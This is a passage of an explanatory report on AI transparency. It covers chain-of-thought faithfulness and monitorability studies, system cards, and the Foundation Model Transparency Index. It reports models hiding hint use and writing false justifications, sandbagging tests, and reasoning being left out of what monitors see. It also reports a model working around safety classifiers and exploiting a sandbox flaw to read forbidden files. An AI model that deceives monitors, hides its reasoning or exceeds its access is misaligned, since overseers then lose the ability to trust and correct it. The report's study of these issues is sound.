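A case counts only if the hint appears to have changed the answer, as when a model picks C without the hint and A with a hint that points to A. A second language model then reads the chain of thought and judges whether it mentions the hint and relies on it. If the text never mentions the hint, the case is recorded as a failure to disclose. The score is the share of counted cases in which the model disclosed the hint, corrected for answers that would have changed by chance.

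The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. When the prompts were potentially harmful, the rates fell to 20% and 29%. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

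These rates cover only cases in which a hint changed the answer, so they don't mean that three quarters of what Claude wrote was untrue. Some of the numbers are also uncertain. The replication tested 30 models and couldn't reproduce the results for R1, which followed wrong hints far less often than Anthropic had reported. The results also depended on which model judged the transcripts. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, found considerably less disclosure than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same R1 transcripts, and nobody has established which is right.

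The replication does suggest that the test can still be informative. Anthropic had stated in system cards that its newer models hardly used hints any more, which would have made the test uninformative, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still followed the black squares to a wrong answer on 24% of eligible questions. A human designed the experiments, and an automated research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran them. The person who wrote them up was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

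All 30 models disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A model that receives a correct hint can often find a sound argument for the answer, which makes it unclear whether the model used the hint. Some models would also have answered correctly on a second attempt without the hint. When the experimenters dropped every question that a model sometimes answered correctly on its own, the gap fell to 19 points but persisted in every model.

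Other researchers have found much higher rates of disclosure. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which misleading hints influenced 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. The reasoning therefore contained an acknowledgement in nearly nine cases out of ten, but a user who saw only the answers would have found none in about two-thirds of cases. The study tested different models from Anthropic's and probably used a different standard of disclosure, so the two sets of rates don't contradict each other.

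Whether a model mentions the hint is also a narrow measure of faithfulness. According to Exame, a 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava shows that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected cases in which models made blatantly illogical steps without acknowledging them, then asked the same models, in a separate chat, to look for such steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning switched off, flagged all 13 of its answers in which humans had confirmed such errors. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Sonnet also raised 40 false alarms in the same set of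 69 questions, so it may have been too ready to call steps illogical.

### Measuring monitorability directly

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tests whether a monitor can predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, rather than whether the model's reasoning is faithful. The company built 13 evaluations of three types, covering 24 environments. In an intervention test, researchers make a change, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. A process test uses problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify which solution the model used. In an outcome-property test, researchers check whether the monitor can predict a feature of the result that they can measure independently, such as whether the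 model cheated on a coding task.

The score is called g-mean². As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, it is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. The score is the product of the two. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and correctly passes 80% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores zero because it passes no honest work, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25.

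OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning did not seriously reduce monitorability in two of OpenAI's large training runs, though two runs are weak evidence about larger ones. Monitors did very badly on a test of whether reasoning about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) is monitorable.

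Model size also matters. A larger model can do more computation in its activations for each token it writes. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could perform about as well as a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". It trained each model in this comparison only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

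In April 2026 the company released most of the datasets, along with a correction to its scoring. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe running each intervention problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. If p₁ and p₀ are the rates of the target behaviour in the two conditions, the estimated effect is:

TE = p₁ − p₀

Suppose a model gives the hinted wrong answer in 21 of 30 runs with the hint and in 3 of 30 without it. TE is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and the hint accounts for about 86% of the hinted answers (0.6 divided by 0.7). If TE is zero or negative, the monitor has nothing to detect, so the researchers drop the problem.

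The original method kept every problem where the estimated effect of the hint was positive. But when a hint has no real effect, about half the estimates are still positive by chance, and the monitor then loses marks for missing an influence that didn't exist. The new method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether there is a convincing effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. This changed one of the company's results, from a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. From about step 600 of the training run onwards, too few problems showed a convincing effect for the score to be meaningful, so the test no longer supports the earlier finding that monitorability fell late in the run.

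Measures that are easier to run do not test whether the written reasoning caused the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to grade each chain of thought for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. The grades would reveal a drift into gibberish, but a model that chose its answer first and then wrote a complete argument for it could get full marks on both.

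### Why unfaithful reasoning can still expose misbehaviour

A monitor doesn't need a full account of the model's computation. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought isn't completely faithful, because the model used that step, but a monitor that knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow the working. Guan and colleagues therefore consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement for safety, and they also think it is hard or even impossible to measure.

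The hint experiments also test the kind of influence that is easiest to leave out of written reasoning. Copying an answer from a note requires no working, so it can happen entirely in the model's activations. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that the model uses when a task needs memory or planning. METR tested this idea with clues that a model could use only by reasoning in text. Its *June–August 2025 progress report* states that the chain of thought then almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using a clue. OpenAI's poor result on sycophancy fits the same pattern, since agreeing with a user takes little reasoning.

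Long tasks also give a monitor more opportunities to catch misbehaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an act of sabotage takes 20 steps and each step has an independent 25% chance of leaving a trace in the text. The chance of leaving no trace at all would be only about 0.3%. That figure is far too optimistic for a model that deliberately conceals its aim, because it would do so at every step and the chances wouldn't be independent. The calculation works for careless misbehaviour, which is probably most of what monitors catch today.

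Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame describes a simulated security test by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, monitored the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records containing violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. The monitor may have accepted a plausible excuse in the chain of thought for an action that would otherwise have looked suspicious, and two models from the same family may also share blind spots. This single result conflicts with most of OpenAI's earlier findings, but it is a good reason to run a monitor that sees only the actions alongside one that also reads the chain of thought.

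### Weaker monitorability in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring, because a model that can't control what it writes will find it hard to hide things from a monitor. By September, the outlook had begun to worsen. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes the system card as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

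OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. They studied how well models solve problems without a chain of thought and control what they write in one, though they call these measures imperfect proxies. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could both increase models' control over their chains of thought.

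AISI reached a similar view from its own tests of models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before.

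This matters for Korbak and colleagues' argument because a model that can solve, without writing, mathematics that would take a student 40 minutes has less need to write out its reasoning. But an agent that works for days on a large software project will probably still need written notes. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

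Developers can at least avoid training that makes a model's written reasoning a worse guide to how it reached its answer. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI aims not to apply strong optimisation pressure directly to the chain of thought. The simplest way to do that is to hide the reasoning from the graders, the software or people who score a model's outputs in training, so that they can't reward reasoning for looking good. The stated aim is looser than a promise never to show graders the reasoning, because "strong" leaves room for exceptions. It also doesn't address indirect pressure, or models that need less text to reach an answer.

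### Who gets to read the raw reasoning

Most leading developers now keep the full chain of thought from their customers. According to *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, all the OpenAI GPT and Google Gemini models it tested provide only a summary of their reasoning. Anthropic's more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, also provide only a summary, whereas its older ones showed the raw text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as R1 can read everything it writes.

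When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said it had decided to hide the raw reasoning after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring. The commercial reason for hiding it is that a rival could train its own model on the text. The safety reason is less obvious but probably better. Korbak and colleagues point out that if users could see the raw reasoning, an offensive or legally awkward passage would embarrass the developer and put it under pressure to train the model to write more presentable reasoning, which could make it useless for monitoring. But users who saw the reasoning could also report problems that the developer had missed, and the paper makes no recommendation either way.

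Hiding a model's written reasoning makes the developer's claims about it much harder to check. In the replication of the hint experiments, OpenAI's models seemed to disclose hints far less often in the GPT-5.6 generation than in GPT-5. But the judge saw only summaries of the reasoning, so the models may have mentioned hints less often, or the summaries may have left the mentions out. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and that matters to anyone who wants to rely on monitoring.

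The safety argument for keeping raw chains of thought secret concerns public release, and it is much weaker against sharing them in confidence with a few evaluators. Yet Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked even AISI to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models, and that AISI thought this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

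## Model cards, system cards and other published documentation

Most outsiders never see a closed model's weights or raw chain of thought, so they depend on the developer's documents about the model. Publishing such a document is disclosure, even if readers cannot understand or check it.

### Datasheets and model cards

Every electronic component comes with a datasheet that describes its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset should also have one, documenting why it was created, what it contains, how it was collected and what it is suitable for. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of the questions, including who paid for the dataset, whether it is a sample of something larger and, if it describes people, whether the information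 came from them or from third parties.

A datasheet doesn't describe the models that people train on the data, and frontier developers publish nothing like one for their training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but doesn't name any of the datasets. It also says that Anthropic's web crawler follows website owners' instructions and doesn't access password-protected pages.

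Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A model card describes what a model is for and how well it works, including for different groups of people. A hospital choosing between two image classifiers could use their cards to see whether either did worse on older patients. According to *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), the original card had nine sections, covering basic facts about the model, its intended use, the factors that might affect its performance, the choice of metrics, the test data, the training data, the numerical results, ethical issues, and any warnings or advice. The same paper reports a concern that model cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

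### What people leave out of model cards

Developers adopted model cards widely but filled them in unevenly. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined all 74,970 model repositories that were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, in October 2022. Only 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The team then checked which sections of the 32,111 cards had anything in them. People filled in the training section most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. This is unfortunate, because a model's limitations and test results are among the most important information on the card for anyone deciding whether to rely on it.

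*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded a much smaller set of 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability. The evaluation result looks far better than Liang's, but the sample is small, and naming a metric takes less work than writing a proper evaluation section. The interpretability gap is less serious than the figure suggests, because an honest entry for most language models would say that nobody can explain the computation.

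### System cards

Model cards suit models that do one job. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and none of the nine original headings is an obvious place to discuss whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A frontier developer's system card (some companies still call it a model card) instead reports what the developer tested before release, what it found, and what it did about the risks.

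The Mythos 5.1 card has more than 200 pages covering severe risks, cybersecurity, misuse, behaviour as an agent, alignment, the model's possible welfare and general capabilities. It includes unfavourable results, such as Anthropic's report that the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers during internal use, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In an outside partner's test, Anthropic also reports, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have been able to access. Publishing such results makes the card more credible, though it doesn't show that Anthropic reported everything it found.

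Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations itself and, like every developer, chose what to leave out. In his blog post *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted Google's brief report on Gemini 3 Pro with Anthropic's 150 pages on Opus 4.5. He much preferred the longer document, but complained that both companies described tests and withheld the results.

A 200-page document also excludes most of the public in practice. *Building trust in AI*, an article about Anthropic's approach on the OECD's AI policy website, acknowledges that standard model cards often fail to communicate key information to non-specialists. Anthropic responded by publishing a simplified report for each model on its website. This is sensible as long as the full card remains available, because a simplified version leaves out the details needed to judge a safety claim.

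### Specifications of intended behaviour

Some developers also publish a description of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks the instructions a model may receive. OpenAI's rules override instructions from a company that builds on the model, and that company's instructions generally override the user's. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the values Anthropic wants the model to have and how to weigh them when they conflict.

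A specification lets readers check whether a developer intended a model's behaviour. If a model refuses to discuss a drug dose, for example, a doctor can look up whether it was meant to. But a specification only records the developer's aims, and readers need test results to see how well the model meets them. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should not tell even white lies. The Mythos 5.1 card reports that this model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false if it judges the harm to be low. A reader with both documents can see that the model falls short of its developer's standard, while a reader with only the card might think the developer intended the behaviour.

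### Checking one claim: Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published policy on severe risks, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the CB-2 threshold if it could functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing novel weapons.

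Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The executive summary justifies this on the grounds that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and didn't improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. Anyone checking the claim therefore has to read the Mythos 5.1 card as well.

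An outsider would need at least five kinds of information to assess the results. The first is the content of the tasks, because a model can fail a test that has little to do with weapons. The second is how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's abilities, because they will underestimate the model if they make little effort. The third is a human baseline, meaning the results people get without the model, because a score is hard to interpret without one. The fourth is the pass mark, preferably one that Anthropic set in advance, and the fifth is the identity and expertise of the people who judged the results.

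The paragraph on chemical and biological risks in the Opus 5.5 executive summary contains none of the five. Anthropic's other cards include some of them. The Mythos 5.1 card divides its evidence into automated tests and exercises run with people. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a later model's card, which describes an exercise with people and gives a comparison figure for Opus 5.5.

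| What an outsider needs | What Anthropic's cards give |
|---|---|
| Task content | The Mythos 5.1 card lists two automated tests for CB-2: designing RNA sequences, and predicting whether a virus's protein shell will package genetic material. The Mythos 5.2 card describes scenarios about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. |
| Elicitation effort | The Mythos 5.1 card states which configuration of the model each section tested. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, participants had 16 hours. |
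| Human baseline | Graders estimated that people would have needed 8.4 working days to reproduce the submissions without Opus 5.5, and 15 without Mythos 5.2. |
| Pass mark | A definition in words. Mowshowitz asks what number would have triggered CB-2. |
| Who judged | Graders scored the submissions, and Anthropic decided whether the model had crossed the threshold. |

The baseline is weak because it is an estimate. A control group working on the same task without the model would provide much better evidence. The Mythos 5.2 card also reports that 13 of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario thought they couldn't have finished in time without the model, but people often misjudge what they could have done under other conditions.

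The same card notes that no submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. This may be the best evidence against CB-2, but interpreting it requires knowing how teams of specialists score without any model. If they also scored about 3, the low score would mean that the task was very hard, and a model that brought other people up to that level might be replacing experts.

The missing pass mark is more serious because Anthropic has also changed the threshold's definition. The threshold used to cover models that could significantly help threat actors develop novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new wording covers only models that can functionally substitute for scarce human expertise, which is strictly harder to reach. He points out that Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card.

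In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet placed the model below the CB-2 threshold. That description sounds close to the threshold's earlier wording. Anthropic may have good reasons to think that expertise is the real bottleneck, but a reader who sees only "CB-2: no" in two successive cards could easily assume that the standard had not changed.

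Outside testing of Opus 5.5 is less helpful than it might seem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as external evaluators, but METR (2026) examined the model's effect on AI research and states that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Anthropic's conclusion is probably right. Mowshowitz calls such determinations "a function of vibes", but he agrees that even the stronger Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2. Still, he relies on evidence that Anthropic collected and selected. An outsider can judge whether the argument is reasonable, but can't repeat the tests or know what result would have changed Anthropic's conclusion.

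### A reporting standard for dangerous capabilities

McCaslin and colleagues designed *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) to address this sort of gap. It is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: how relevant the test is to a real threat, how it was built and scored, how testers elicited the model's abilities, how the model performed, how humans or another baseline performed, and how the developer interpreted the results. McCaslin and colleagues also wrote examples of reporting they consider exemplary.

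Developers can use the standard as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade existing reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) graded three frontier model reports from spring 2025. The developers had published all three before the standard existed, so any gaps were departures from good practice rather than broken commitments. According to the paper, several developers already share many details of their tests with government AI safety institutes, but publishing more would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the methods.

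STREAM would help only partly with the Opus 5.5 claim. Its first version concentrates on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, whereas much of the evidence about CB-2 comes from exercises in which people work with the model for hours. Grading a report against STREAM also can't establish that the report is true. A developer could describe its baseline, graders and scoring in full detail and still have chosen a test that misses the danger, though the description would give an outside biologist a chance to notice.

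### Late cards and corrected cards

A system card is most useful on the day a model comes out, when customers are deciding whether to adopt it and outside researchers are deciding what to test. Anthropic dated the Opus 5.5 card 22 September 2026, the day it launched the model. Other cards have come late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. In the meantime, a Google product lead told TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model for safety but had not published a card because it considered the release experimental.

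Calling the release experimental was a poor reason to delay the model card. The label may warn users to expect faults, but it doesn't reduce the harm a dangerous model could do once the public can use it. If Google had finished its safety tests, it could have published at least a short account of them with the model. A card published three weeks later can still inform later customers, but critics have by then lost their best chance to object, which is before people start using the model.

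Developers also need to correct their cards. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, but the model's *System Card* (2025) originally stated that Anthropic had used only the public training set. According to the correction, the reported scores came from a separate set of puzzles on which Anthropic had not trained the model. Without the correction, a researcher comparing models would have misjudged how much this one had been trained on the benchmark.

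A one-word correction can change the scope of a commitment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 first described a commitment covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Four days after its first round of corrections, Anthropic changed this to the narrower "all future frontier models" and said it was restoring the original commitment's wording. Anthropic recorded both versions in a dated changelog, so readers can compare them with the Opus 4.5 card and judge the explanation. If a developer silently replaced the file, only someone who had kept the old copy would notice.

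### Telling redaction from omission

Developers withhold material for several reasons. A detailed test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon, and a full description of a safeguard could help an attacker get around it. Publishing test questions can spoil the test, because later models may train on the answers. Developers also want to keep their training methods from competitors. These are examples of the deliberate secrecy that Burrell describes, and some of it is clearly justified.

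Readers can check whether a developer has marked what it removed from a document. In August, Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), a companion to its system cards, with a section on the scope of the redactions. When a removal is marked, readers can ask what was there and who has seen it. They usually discover an unmarked omission only by comparing the document with a checklist such as STREAM or with another developer's card.

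A developer's stated reason for withholding an item should also fit that item. Of the five things an outsider would need to check the CB-2 claim, only the task content is obviously hazardous, and a developer could still publish a harmless sample question. A terrorist would be unlikely to benefit from knowing how many graders there were, what qualifications they had, how long the testers spent on elicitation or how well people did without the model. A pass mark might reveal a little about which models are worth misusing, but the developer already reveals more when it announces that a model has reached CB-1.

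When publishing material would be hazardous, the developer can show it in confidence to an outside expert and publish the expert's opinion on whether the redaction was necessary. A developer that won't publish a detail, explain why or show it to anyone outside gives readers no grounds to think the omission is justified.

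## Scoring developers on disclosure: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Anyone who reads a system card closely can find gaps in it, but one card doesn't show whether other developers disclose more. The best-known attempt to compare developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they have made public. (Foundation models are general-purpose models that people adapt to many uses. They include frontier models and also much smaller ones.)

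The index measures what companies disclose. The researchers rely on companies' own statements, so a company earns a point for publishing specific enough information, whether or not it is true.

As of mid-October 2026, the latest edition was from December 2025, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting its scores. The same scores appear in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a separate annual report that Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) summarises.

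### How a company earns a point

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) divides its 100 questions, or indicators, into three domains. The 34 upstream indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. The 30 model indicators cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company released it. The 36 downstream indicators cover how people use the model and what the company does about misuse.

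One upstream indicator covers how the developer acquires its training data. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, which houses the index, shows that Anthropic earned this point with a passage from the Claude 4 system card. The passage lists public web pages, private data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. Naming the kinds of source is enough for this point, but other indicators require developers to name the five largest sources of each kind, which is much harder. IBM was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data.

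One of the model indicators requires a developer to evaluate the model's risks before release and publish the results at release. Only four of the 13 companies did both: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google did not get the point for Gemini 2.5, whose first model card came out about three weeks late.

One downstream indicator covers the policy on keeping and deleting users' data. OpenAI got the point and Anthropic did not, because Anthropic's policy left unclear how a deletion request would affect the training data for models in training and future models. OpenAI scored and Anthropic didn't on only one other indicator, which concerned rewards for people who report flaws.

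Two researchers independently score each company on every indicator. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. They then sent each company its draft scores and gave it a week to begin responding. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. Scores rose by nearly ten points on average, mostly because of these responses. Without this stage, the 2025 average would have been about 31.

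### Three editions

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the evidence | The research team | The developers | Seven developers, and the research team for the other six |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | A revised 100, of which 9 are unchanged |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

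*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) aimed to inform a muddled debate with data and to encourage developers to share more. For that edition, the team searched for information that companies had already published. For the second, they asked 19 developers to write their own reports, and 14 did so, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024).

Much of the rise from 37 to 58 came from facts that companies first published in those reports. Companies added new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and for AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, the new information accounted for about half of their points. Some additions took little effort, such as several companies' clarification that they did not use human labour to create training data, but others disclosed for the first time how much computation companies had used to train their main models.

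The researchers contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition, and only seven agreed to write reports. The researchers wrote reports for six others that they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined and received no score. One company said it declined because its team was too busy.

The average score in 2025 was 40.69. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rounds this to 41, while the paper's abstract gives 40, which most press reports repeat.

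### The 2025 results

The table gives each company's total and its points on the ten indicators on the model's risks and the safeguards against them. The scores out of ten are calculated from the percentages that Wan and colleagues publish for each topic.

| Company and model | Total out of 100 | Risks and safeguards, out of 10 | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 9 | Company |
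| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | 4 | Company |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 6 | Company |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 7 | Research team |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 3 | Company |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | 5 | Company |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 7 | Company |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 2 | Research team |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 1 | Company |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 0 | Research team |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | 1 | Research team |
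| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | 0 | Research team |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 0 | Research team |

Companies disclosed least about training data, earning 15% of the available points on indicators such as the data's size and mix of languages. They earned 25% on how much people use the models and for what, 26% on computing power, and 29% on the models' impact. The developers whose models probably took the most computation to train disclosed the least about that computation.

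Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap can inflate a model's scores. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards work.

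Five of the companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that works on the safety of frontier AI. All five scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. They also observe that these companies have the staff to write detailed usage policies, which earn downstream points, but guard information about how they build their models. The second explanation seems better supported because it accounts for where the points came from. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most three of the 34 upstream points.

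Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that what a company discloses depends largely on its own choices. IBM scored 95, which shows that full answers are possible for some models. But IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and Writer put its model's cost at $7–8 million. These are small sums by frontier standards, so neither company's training recipe is likely to be as valuable a secret as OpenAI's. The top three companies also sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers do before buying a model. Amazon sells mainly to businesses too and scored 39, so the type of customer can't fully explain the differences in scores.

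Several companies gave reasons for withholding information. For 27 indicators, Anthropic repeated the statement that the information was proprietary. Google declined to disclose information on 30 indicators and sometimes gave a specific reason. For example, it said that exact computation figures, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods. Readers can question a specific reason, just as they can question a marked redaction in a system card.

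### What the fall from 58 to 41 shows

The team announced the 2025 edition under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). The 17-point fall in one year is weaker evidence of a decline than it looks, because the two editions scored different companies on different questions, using evidence that different people gathered.

The change of companies explains most of the fall. Five developers left the index after 2024, including the one that had scored 85. They had averaged a little over 60, and their departure lowered the overall average by about three points. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which lowered it by another eight or nine. The nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points on average, about a third of the total fall.

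Two of those nine, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores of the other seven, which wrote reports both years, fell by less than two points on average, but IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other five all lost points.

The indicators also changed. Nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. They deliberately raised the standard for some. In 2024 a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for after the initial training. A company that repeated its 2024 answers word for word could therefore lose points. Other changes made points easier to get, such as asking for the five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

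Comparing what the same company disclosed about the same topic in both years gives the best evidence of a real decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs stated that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and gave figures for computation, energy and carbon emissions. In 2025, it gave none of these for its new model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. It also explained in the GPT-4 system card how automated systems and human reviewers enforced its usage policies with warnings, suspensions and bans, but included much less about enforcement in the o3 card. The old documents are still available, but they describe older models.

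Wan and colleagues give these withdrawals only as examples, without a total, so the size of the decline across the industry is unclear. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Some of the new refusals came from companies the team had not scored before, but the drop is still a bad sign for a project that depends largely on companies volunteering information.

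The earlier rise from 37 to 58 needs similar caution. For the six companies that did not write reports in 2025, the team supplemented its own search with an AI agent. The agent found relevant information that people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, though it also missed things that people found, and people made all the final judgements. In 2023 the team had relied on its own search for every company, so it probably overlooked some disclosures that would have earned points. If so, part of the 2024 rise came from finding information that was already public.

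### Meta and Mistral

Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Meta wrote its own report in both years, so a change in who gathered the evidence can't explain the fall. Wan and colleagues document several kinds of information that Meta stopped disclosing. Its technical report on Llama 2 had listed the kinds of content the model should avoid, such as help with crime, hateful material and unqualified medical advice. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and disclosed no equivalent list. It also no longer disclosed the stages of training or the instructions it gave to people who created training data.

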